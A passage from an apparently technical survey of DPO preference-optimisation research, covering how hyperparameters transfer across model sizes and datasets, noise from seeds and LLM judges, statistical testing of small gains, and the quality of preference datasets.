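If the averages run from −1 to 1, a setting at 0.5 has a regret of 0.25. The best setting always has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. Regret is relative to the settings tried, so if they all score about the same, a setting with a regret of 1 is only slightly worse than the best.

A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with a beta of 0.01 was the best of the nine shared settings at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 billion, it was almost the worst choice available, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8 billion its regret was only 0.287.

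The exact regrets should be read with some caution. Mahadik and colleagues report that the same one of the nine settings won at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its regret at 4 billion should therefore be the same in both cases, but they give it as 0.028 when the setting is chosen on the 8-billion model and 0.251 when it is chosen on the 14-billion model.

The full rankings of the nine settings were more alike between models of similar size than between small and large models. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. On the chat benchmarks, it was 0.70 between the two smallest Qwen3 models and between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three largest. All six correlations between a small and a large model were negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. With nine settings, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be distinguishable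 from chance, so the weaker ones are little evidence individually. But a team that tuned DPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model to save compute would have had no reason to trust the result at 4 billion. Li used one learning rate at every size, which may have contributed to that study's reversal between methods.

Results for models of similar size from different families did not agree reliably either. The correlation was 0.67 between the smallest Qwen3 and Llama models, −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3B, and −0.40 between the two 8-billion-parameter models.

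### Moving a setting to another dataset

Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models:

| Qwen3 model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best used on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best used on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
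| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with a single seed, so chance could have determined some of the rankings where scores were close. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the same corner of the hyperparameter grid performed best on UltraFeedback at four consecutive model sizes.

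The cause is less certain. UltraFeedback is much smaller than Dolci, so one pass took about 469 updates instead of 2,031, and a higher learning rate may partly make up for the shorter training. The two sets of runs also used different text length limits. With only one alternative dataset, it is unclear how common such a reversal is. *Tulu 3* reports a milder example, in which the better of two learning rates for its 70-billion-parameter model depended on the mix of preference data.

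The best beta probably also depends on the preference pairs. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier study, β-DPO, which divided pairs by whether the gap between the two answers was small or large. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on the small-gap pairs but raised it from 7% to 31% on the large-gap pairs. Fan and colleagues explain that a high beta concentrates the training signal on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, which suits data with many extreme pairs. When most gaps are small, a low beta lets the pairs contribute more evenly.

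Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets. They tried three betas and three learning rates in pilot runs on HH and UltraFeedback, and settled on values that earlier papers had used. Some of the differences they found between datasets may reflect how well those values suited each one.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide

Mahadik and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest DPO loss on 1,300 pairs held out from training. These settings had an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

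Losses under different betas are not comparable, which is part of the problem. But even among runs with the same beta, the correlation between low loss and good overall performance ranged from −0.67 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.67 at 14 billion. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, does not depend on the scale of beta. It predicted performance almost perfectly for the two smallest models and hardly at all for the three largest.

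A deeper problem is that the loss is computed on existing pairs of answers, while users see what the model writes. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse one way the loss can improve without making the model more likely to write the preferred answer. Probabilities must add to one, so when training makes a rejected answer less likely, something else must become more likely. This tends to be whatever was already most likely, which may be neither answer in the pair. In a toy example with three options, they first trained a model to choose option 0 and then lowered the probability of option 1. Option 2 also lost probability, and only option 0 gained. In DPO, the preferred answer can lose probability as option 2 did, even while the loss falls.

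Validation loss is sometimes informative. In preliminary searches with betas up to 1, Mahadik and colleagues found that low loss correlated with good static scores (0.67 on average) but only weakly with good chat scores (0.16). Those searches used a different form of SFT, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the main experiments.

### Chat benchmarks, static benchmarks and two judges

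At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks was ten times the best rate for the chat benchmarks. Five of the seven static benchmarks compare the probabilities the model gives to a list of choices, whereas every chat benchmark scores a whole written reply.

The static benchmarks also rank the settings differently from one another. The average correlation between two static benchmarks' rankings was between −0.10 and 0.27 depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat benchmarks. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using several chat benchmarks to choose a setting for conversation, then checking for losses on the static ones. Agreement between chat benchmarks does not prove that they measure quality well, because they share a judge and may share its biases.

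To test the effect of the judge, the team scored the same answers with both Qwen3-Next-80B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. For the four larger Qwen3 models, the two judges' overall chat rankings of the nine settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. The judges agreed less on single benchmarks, and at 14 billion parameters their correlation on MT-Bench was only 0.45. At 0.6 billion, even the overall correlation was negative, at −0.27, which is another reason not to tune on a very small model. The answers at that size may have differed too little for the judges to tell them apart.

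On Llama 8B, three of the four chat benchmarks agreed closely with one another, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with each of them. A team that used AlpacaEval 2 alone would have ranked the settings quite differently from a team that used any of the other three.

### How unequal tuning produces a false winner

Suppose a new method and DPO are equally good. Each has nine possible settings, which for both methods give win rates of 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24%. The new method's developers try all nine and report 24%. For DPO, they copy a setting from an earlier paper that used another model and dataset. If that setting is no better here than a random pick, DPO scores 19% on average, and the new method seems to lead by an average of 5 points. The new method beats DPO with eight of the nine settings they could have copied and ties with the other.

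Trying three random settings for DPO would cut the average lead to about 2.2 points, and only trying all nine would be sure to remove it. Running more seeds would not help, because each method would score about the same each time and the false lead would look more certain.

Real searches are often uneven because new methods tend to have more hyperparameters. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three betas for DPO, but three betas and five values of a further hyperparameter for its normalised version, which makes 15 combinations in a full grid. The counts for SimPO and its normalised version are almost equal, at 15 and 16. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a more even procedure, with seven betas for DPO and twelve combinations for SimPO, followed by four more learning rates for the two best settings of each method. However, the first stage uses a single learning rate, so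 it can discard a beta that would have done well at another.

### Performance away from the best setting

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticised the habit of comparing a tuned new method with a baseline at fixed settings. They also pointed out that most users lack the resources for a wide hyperparameter search, so a method's typical score may matter more to them than its best one. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a length-normalised version of DPO. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, about seven times as many as Mahadik and colleagues used.

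The three methods performed similarly at their best settings. DPO's answers beat SimPO's in 47.5% of comparisons and lost in 51.1%, as scored by a separate reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues then compared the 75th-percentile run of each method, which did better than three quarters of that method's runs. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model.

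This is some evidence that SimPO and LN-DPO are easier to tune, but the result depends on the ranges searched. DPO's betas ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5 and LN-DPO's from 1.0 to 3.5. A high beta keeps a DPO model close to its reference model, so a range with several high values will include runs that learn little. A search of DPO only between 0.01 and 0.05 might have found it just as easy to tune.

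### Changing the gradient method

Mahadik and colleagues used AdamW throughout, while *OPTune* (2024) used RMSProp and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used Adafactor. The choice of optimiser can therefore also make published scores differ.

Direct tests of the optimiser's effect are rare. The clearest is in *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026), which introduces an optimiser called Soren. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update about equally strong in all its main directions, while Soren evens out these strengths only partly. After DPO on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average score on six static benchmarks was 57.6 with AdamW, 59.6 with Muon and 61.1 with Soren. If these gaps hold up, the choice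 of optimiser affects scores at least as much as the choice of loss, to which Li attributes a 1-point difference.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the gaps. All the gradient methods were run with the same three learning rates, the highest of which was 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best rate in supervised fine-tuning was about a third of AdamW's, so a shared range can easily favour one of them. On the same preference dataset, the best AdamW rate for every Qwen3 model was 4 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the highest rate tried here, although the models and betas differed. The experiment also used only one model and no chat benchmark. In an earlier test, *Adam-mini* (2024) found a smaller difference after RLHF, with MT-Bench scores of 5.54 for AdamW and 5.68 for Adam-mini.

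None of these three experiments shows whether changing the gradient method would alter the ranking of DPO and its variants.

### Short trials on the target model

Since good settings transfer poorly, Mahadik and colleagues recommend a small search on the model and dataset that the developer intends to use. To reduce the compute this requires, they checked how early in training the final ranking of settings can be predicted. After 600 of the 2,031 updates, or about 30% of the run, the correlation with the final ranking on all benchmarks was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smaller Qwen3 models. It was 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the best setting after 600 updates was also the best at the end, whereas the setting taken from the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst.

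Training nine settings for 30% of a full run each takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs. Finishing the best two adds 1.4, for a total of 4.1 instead of 9. These figures exclude evaluation, which accounted for 29% of the computing in this study.

Early rankings can change a lot, so it is sensible to keep more than one candidate. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking at 1.7 billion parameters after 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but this rose to 0.72 after 30%. The learning rate in these runs declined gradually over the full length of training, so a developer who copies the approach should start full-length runs and stop them early. A short run with its own faster decline might rank the settings differently.

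More elaborate search methods help only with a larger budget. Mahadik and colleagues compared four of them with random search in simulations, estimating scores for settings that fell between those they had measured. With time for about 16 full runs, CQR, which predicts the results of untried settings from finished runs, beat random search under all four ways of estimating the missing scores. With time for about two runs, no method did detectably better than random search. They also released the measured scores so that others can repeat such tests without repeating the training.

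## Random variation between runs and the statistics of small gains

Mahadik and colleagues trained each DPO setting with a single seed, so they could not tell how much a score would change if they repeated the run. If two runs of one method can differ by two points, a two-point lead for another method is weak evidence that it is better. Scores vary because of the training seed, the answers the model samples, the choice of test prompts, mistakes by the judge, and rounding in the hardware and software.

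### Test questions and sampled answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of equally suitable questions would give a different score. Prediction variance arises because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction variance, while using more questions reduces the error from both.

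HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 points. The standard error of the gap between two such models is about 5.5 points. The gap therefore has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

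A paired comparison can do better by using the fact that similar models tend to fail on the same questions. For models A and B, the variance of the gap on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the two models' results rise and fall together, the larger the covariance term and the smaller the noise. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the 11-point threshold to 8, and that also averaging many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Prediction noise usually made up most of the noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, so generating more answers often reduces the total considerably. These measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, and win rates from an LLM judge may behave differently.

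### What temperature zero leaves in

A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum therefore depends slightly on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the model then continues the answer from that token.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured accuracy across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that it varied with 16-bit numbers but hardly at all with 32-bit ones. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that switching between two common 16-bit formats changes a model's answers even on the same hardware. They reduced the problem by recomputing the last layer in 32-bit precision whenever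 the top tokens were nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

LLM judges also vary between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on identical answers from ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. It changed its verdict at least once on roughly one comparison in eight, and the flip rate among those comparisons was about 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10%.

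Most of this variation averages out over hundreds of prompts. With Gemini as judge, the set of top models stayed the same in all ten runs. Even so, four to six of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate statistically, which Ayyagari attributes to the limited number of prompts and not to the judge's inconsistency. With the noisier Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the flip rates may differ elsewhere.

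Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that averaging reduces the noise from test items, equivalent prompt wordings and repeated runs, but leaves the effect of fixed choices such as the judge model or scoring method. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on tool use by AI agents, one judge's agreement with the correct labels varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, but fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a single sentence replaced its detailed scoring instructions. The effect of replacing the instructions was different with another judge and model.

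### Training seeds

Rerunning an evaluation cannot show how much a model would change if its developers trained it again. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores when only the seed changes between training runs. They first average the last few saved versions of each model to smooth out fluctuations late in training. Because repeated runs are too expensive for large models, they suggest using the variation among those saved versions as a substitute.

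The usual error bars can miss variation caused by the random seed. Wang compared pairs of models whose training differed only in the seed. If the seed added no variation beyond what the error bars already cover, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% differed significantly on one question-answering test, while fewer than 5% did on another benchmark, HellaSwag.

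In preference optimisation, a run can also fail altogether with one seed and succeed with the next. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models with online DPO using three seeds per setting. They compared choosing the training pairs at random with an active method, which favours prompts on which the model is uncertain and pairs with a large gap in implied reward. These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, in per cent, with standard deviations across seeds:

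| Model and data | Judge or reward model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness | Skywork | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | DeBERTa | 73.7 ± 38.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 |

With the same model and the same reward model, active selection seems to beat random pairs by 23 points in the third row and trail them by 37 in the fourth. The very large standard deviations suggest that variation between runs explains the reversal. In the third row, the mean and standard deviation for random pairs would fit two runs at about 96% and one at about 29%. A team that ran one seed per approach could have reported a large advantage for either.

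### Seeds that changed nothing

Repeating a run with a new seed is useful only if the seed affects the code that makes the random choices. DPO starts from existing model weights, so the seed changes little except the order of the training examples. In PyTorch, DistributedSampler can set this order. It has its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the programmer supplies another.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* explains that in Li's training framework, runs labelled with different seeds went through the data in the same order and made identical updates to the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456. Because the three runs repeated the same training, their identical scores do not show that DPO is stable across seeds.

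Li noticed the problem, corrected the code and retrained the main offline methods at that size. Together with the comparison of 20 methods, this gives three different figures for DPO on the same benchmark:

| Runs | Seeds | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 labels, 1 distinct run | 51.18 | 0 |
| After the correction | 3 | 49.08 | 0.61 |
| Comparison of 20 methods | 5 | 49.76 | 2.27 |

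The original score was 1.6 points higher than the best of the three corrected runs, which scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22. The original data order probably favoured DPO by chance, and favoured SimPO even more, since SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7% after the correction. The correction also widened the gap between DPO and IPO from 1.2 points to 3.2, yet Li still cites a 1.2-point spread as a reason to expect the DPO variants to score alike.

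The standard deviations of 0.61 and 2.27 do not necessarily conflict, because such small samples measure spread very poorly. The first figure comes from dividing by the number of runs, but the usual formula for a sample divides by one less and gives 0.75. If scores follow a normal distribution, three runs with a standard deviation of 0.75 are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.4 to 4.7, and five runs with 2.27 are compatible with about 1.4 to 6.5. Li suggests that DPO is less stable at 3 billion parameters, where two runs gave a standard deviation of 2.01. The five-seed figure at 1.5 billion is larger, so there is no good evidence of a difference in stability.

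Some of the reported spread across the five seeds may come from something other than training. In the comparison of 20 methods, 12 ended with exactly the same training loss under all five seeds, which Li attributes to the same fault. Yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20 methods. It is hard to see how identical training could produce this variation, given that the identical DPO runs had earlier received identical scores.

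Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs with the corrected code, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size is based on effectively one run of each method. If scores at that size have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is 2.8 points.

### ORPO's four-point lead

ORPO had the highest average of the 20 methods, 53.89% with a standard deviation of 0.60, against DPO's 49.76% and 2.27. Its lead was 4.12 points before rounding. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that their spreads are equal, works as follows:

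1. The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty in both averages: √(0.60²/5 + 2.27²/5) = 1.05 points.
2. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives t = 4.12 / 1.05 = 3.9.
3. Welch's formula gives about 4.6 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information there is about the spread. The number is low because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five DPO runs.
4. With 4.6 degrees of freedom, a t of 3.9 gives a p-value of about 0.013.

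If ORPO and DPO were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would therefore occur about 1.3% of the time. This p-value of about 0.013 is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but Li compared 19 methods with DPO. With 19 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026, and ORPO's p-value is about five times that.

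ORPO may still be better than DPO. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for its lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Four of the 19 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. Two of the four favoured the alternative and two favoured DPO. However, every comparison used the same five DPO runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, all 19 alternatives would look better by comparison.

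### What five seeds can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a gain of 1 point or more. The true figure is much larger.

If two methods both have DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 and each is run five times, the standard error of the difference between their means is 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points. To pass the 0.0026 threshold, t has to exceed about 4.3, so the observed lead must be at least 4.3 × 1.44 = 6.2 points. A method with a true lead of 6.2 points would pass only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection would require a true lead of about 7.7 points. Even with a standard deviation of 1.66, the pooled value for ORPO and DPO, it would require more than 5.5 points.

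A true gain of 1 point would pass the test less than 1% of the time. Li equates 1 point with an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which would imply a standard deviation of only 1.25 points. Even then, the test would detect the gain only about 2% of the time.

A null result can be compatible with a true difference of several points between two methods. A variant that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss scored 0.11 points higher than DPO, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −3.3 to +3.5 points. To show that two methods are equal to within a point, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and +1.

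More seeds would make small gains easier to detect, and small models make the extra runs practical. With a standard deviation of 2.27 and the same threshold, about 20 runs of each method would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. Detecting a 1-point gain would take about 155 runs of each. The existing 100 training runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so 155 runs for each of the 20 methods would take roughly 930 GPU-hours, about four times the compute budget of the whole study. For a 7-billion-parameter model, at about six hours per DPO run, 155 runs of DPO alone would also take about 930 hours.

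### Seventy ways to divide eight methods

Gorbatovski and colleagues asked whether their four pairwise methods did better as a group than their four pointwise ones. They used a permutation test, which needs no assumption about how scores are distributed. If the type of loss made no difference, the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the eight methods into two groups of four would be as likely to produce a large gap. There are 70 such divisions:

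8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the first group leads the second by at least as much as the pairwise methods led the pointwise ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all four measures: both forms of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. No other division could produce as large a gap, so p was 1/70, or 0.014, on each measure. At 3 billion parameters, p was again 0.014 on two measures, but it was 0.057 on the length-controlled win rate and 0.443 on MT-Bench.

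With eight methods, 0.014 is the smallest p-value this test can produce, so the p-value would have been the same if the pairwise methods had led by 50 points instead of 5. No result could be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four measures, which would require a p-value of 0.0125 or less. The four results at 8 billion parameters are also not independent, because they come from the same trained models.

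The test also assumes that nobody chose the grouping to fit the scores. Sorting the methods into the four best and the four worst after seeing the scores would always give a p-value of 0.014. Here the grouping follows from the form of the losses. The same complete separation appeared with Mistral 7B, which is more persuasive than the p-value because it shows that the pattern was not limited to one starting model.

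### Two hundred prompts and a fallible judge

Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts for each win rate. For a method that wins half the time, this gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. They chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is about the number needed to distinguish a true win rate of 60% from 50%.

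The sample is too small to rank the best methods against one another. If the results are independent, GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO is well outside the margin.

Judge errors make real differences look smaller. Suppose a model's answer is truly better on 60% of prompts and the judge is right 70% of the time, as in this study, with its errors falling at random. The model wins 70% of the comparisons it deserves to win and 30% of the ones it deserves to lose:

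0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

If random judging errors shrink a 10-point advantage over an even split to 4 points, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 1,225 prompts instead of 200, because the required number grows with the square of the factor by which the advantage shrinks. If the judge instead favours one method systematically, for example because its answers are longer, adding prompts makes the wrong answer look more certain.

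Larger benchmarks still have wide margins of error. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, Gorbatovski and colleagues report scores of 21.5% for SimPO and 19.0% for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, each with a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. The intervals overlap, and they do not include variation between training seeds.

### The best of many settings

Developers usually try many settings and report the best one, which inflates the score even if every setting is equally good. Suppose each setting has a true score of 50%, and the scores of individual runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 3 runs will average 51.7%, the best of 9 will average 53.0%, and the best of 27 will average 54.0%. A method with 27 settings would then appear to beat an identical method with 3 by more than 2 points on average.

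The inflation from picking the best setting grows slowly once a search is large. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 44 settings for ORPO and 24 for DPO on Mistral. The best of 44 equally good settings exceeds the best of 24 by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, so this imbalance alone could not create a large lead.

A single exceptional run is a more serious concern. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO's best setting scored 3.9 points above the average of its next two, while DPO's best was only 1.0 point above. ORPO's best setting may really be that much better, or the run may have been lucky, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

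Spangher and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using different measures to choose each method's best run and to calculate its win rate. Chance variation in the judge's verdicts therefore could not affect which run they chose, but a run that turned out well by chance in training could still have scored well on both measures. Removing that luck would require retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and excluding the originally selected run from the average.

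## Varying the preference data

Repeating training with new seeds shows how much a score varies by chance, but every run still uses the same preference pairs. Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected scores much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Researchers have since run experiments to find what makes one preference dataset better than another, and some theory explains why the answer can depend on the algorithm.

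### Five open datasets under one recipe

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, kept the training settings fixed for each model and changed only the dataset. They trained eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with a length-normalised form of DPO and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Two of the datasets are general mixtures: TuluDPO, which was used to train Tulu 3, and a collection named after the ORPO method. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming examples.

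The team also scored both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In all the datasets except the programming one, it agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The "filtered" columns give the scores after the team removed the pairs on which it disagreed:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
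| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

TuluDPO gave the best average of the five datasets for all eight models. Second place is uncertain because the scores of UltraFeedback and the ORPO mixture are swapped between the main results and the appendix for at least four models. An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. The programming data raised Llama's score on HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

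TuluDPO's lead may be partly due to the experimental set-up. TuluDPO has about 270,000 preference pairs, compared with about 60,000 in UltraFeedback. Each model made one or two passes over its dataset, so those trained on TuluDPO received more than four times as many updates. Djuhera and colleagues also took the hyperparameters for Llama and Qwen from the Tulu 3 recipe. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best setting can change completely between datasets, so using a fixed setting can favour some datasets over others. None of the 14 benchmarks uses an LLM judge to compare chat replies, so the ranking may not hold on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, which do.

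### Building UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the best parts of all five datasets into a smaller one, UltraMix:

1. They kept pairs with a clear prompt that was not very easy, as rated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with a preferred answer that the reward model also scored higher.
2. They dropped the pairs whose preferred answers had the lowest rewards, with a much stricter cut for the programming data, and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs.
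3. They added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and programming, and then 3,000 on reasoning and information seeking.

The final 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO, beat the full TuluDPO dataset by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models. No single filter achieved this. With Llama, the reward filter alone gave 51.7 and the prompt-quality filter alone gave 53.3, both below TuluDPO's 54.0. The full recipe gave 56.0.

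It is harder to say how much of this gain would carry over to new tests. The 170,000-pair version led TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and trailed it on two of the small models. Djuhera and colleagues saw that this version was weak on programming, mathematics and instruction following, added data for those skills, and measured the result on the same benchmarks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the data to those benchmarks.

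The last step is also puzzling because adding 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the data, supposedly raised Llama's average by 0.7 points. The published composition implies that the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell from about 17,000 to 8,000 at the same step, so the two versions probably differ by much more than the 3,000 added pairs.

### Wrong labels and divided annotators

The filtered scores in the table are evidence on label noise. Removing the disputed pairs improved the score in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though it left less data. These gains are as large as many published gains for a new loss. They don't prove that the removed labels were wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. A control that removed the same number of pairs at random would have made the case stronger. But there are independent reasons to expect errors in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scored its answers,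 often giving both answers in a pair the same score, and its creators reported only 59 to 68% agreement with people.

Some pairs have no right label, because people disagree. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out what this means for the ideal model. If a share α of raters prefers y⁺, perfect training with DPO or RLHF would give

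π\*(y⁺|x) / π\*(y⁻|x) = [ π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

With beta at 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the original ratio by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a 90% majority by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Yet both pairs look identical in most datasets, which use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. If a dataset records every preference as unanimous, the ideal ratio is infinite, and how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Two teams using the same pairs and loss can therefore end up with quite different models.

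### Active and random selection

A developer who cannot label every pair might label only the most informative ones. Oh and colleagues tested this idea in online DPO by comparing random selection with active selection, which uses the model's own uncertainty and implicit rewards. Both methods had the same prompts, the same number of labels and 625 training steps. The experiments covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of data, and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

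Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, for example, Qwen3 1.7B reached 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with active selection. Active selection led by more than 5 points in five comparisons, but in each of these the random runs had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more, which suggests that at least one random run had collapsed. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection.

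Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. When Gemma 2B was trained on harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with random selection but barely changed with active selection. On UltraFeedback with a stronger judge, however, scores fell by more than 9 points with both methods. Win rates can rise despite this kind of damage. In one Gemma run, the win rate rose above 70% even though the replies shrank from about 206 characters to nothing.

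Choosing which prompts to train on seems to help in offline DPO. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sampled five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would beat each of the others. The variance of these probabilities is near zero when the answers are equally good and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when every comparison is one-sided. They prove that a prompt with low variance can produce only a small update to the model. Across two models and two datasets, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 length-corrected points on AlpacaEval 2.

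They also report that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts gave a better model than training on the whole dataset (34.3% to 32.5%). This result is less convincing, since the smaller run made far fewer updates at the same learning rate and they show no run on a random 10%. They describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, although GPT-4 produced the scores.

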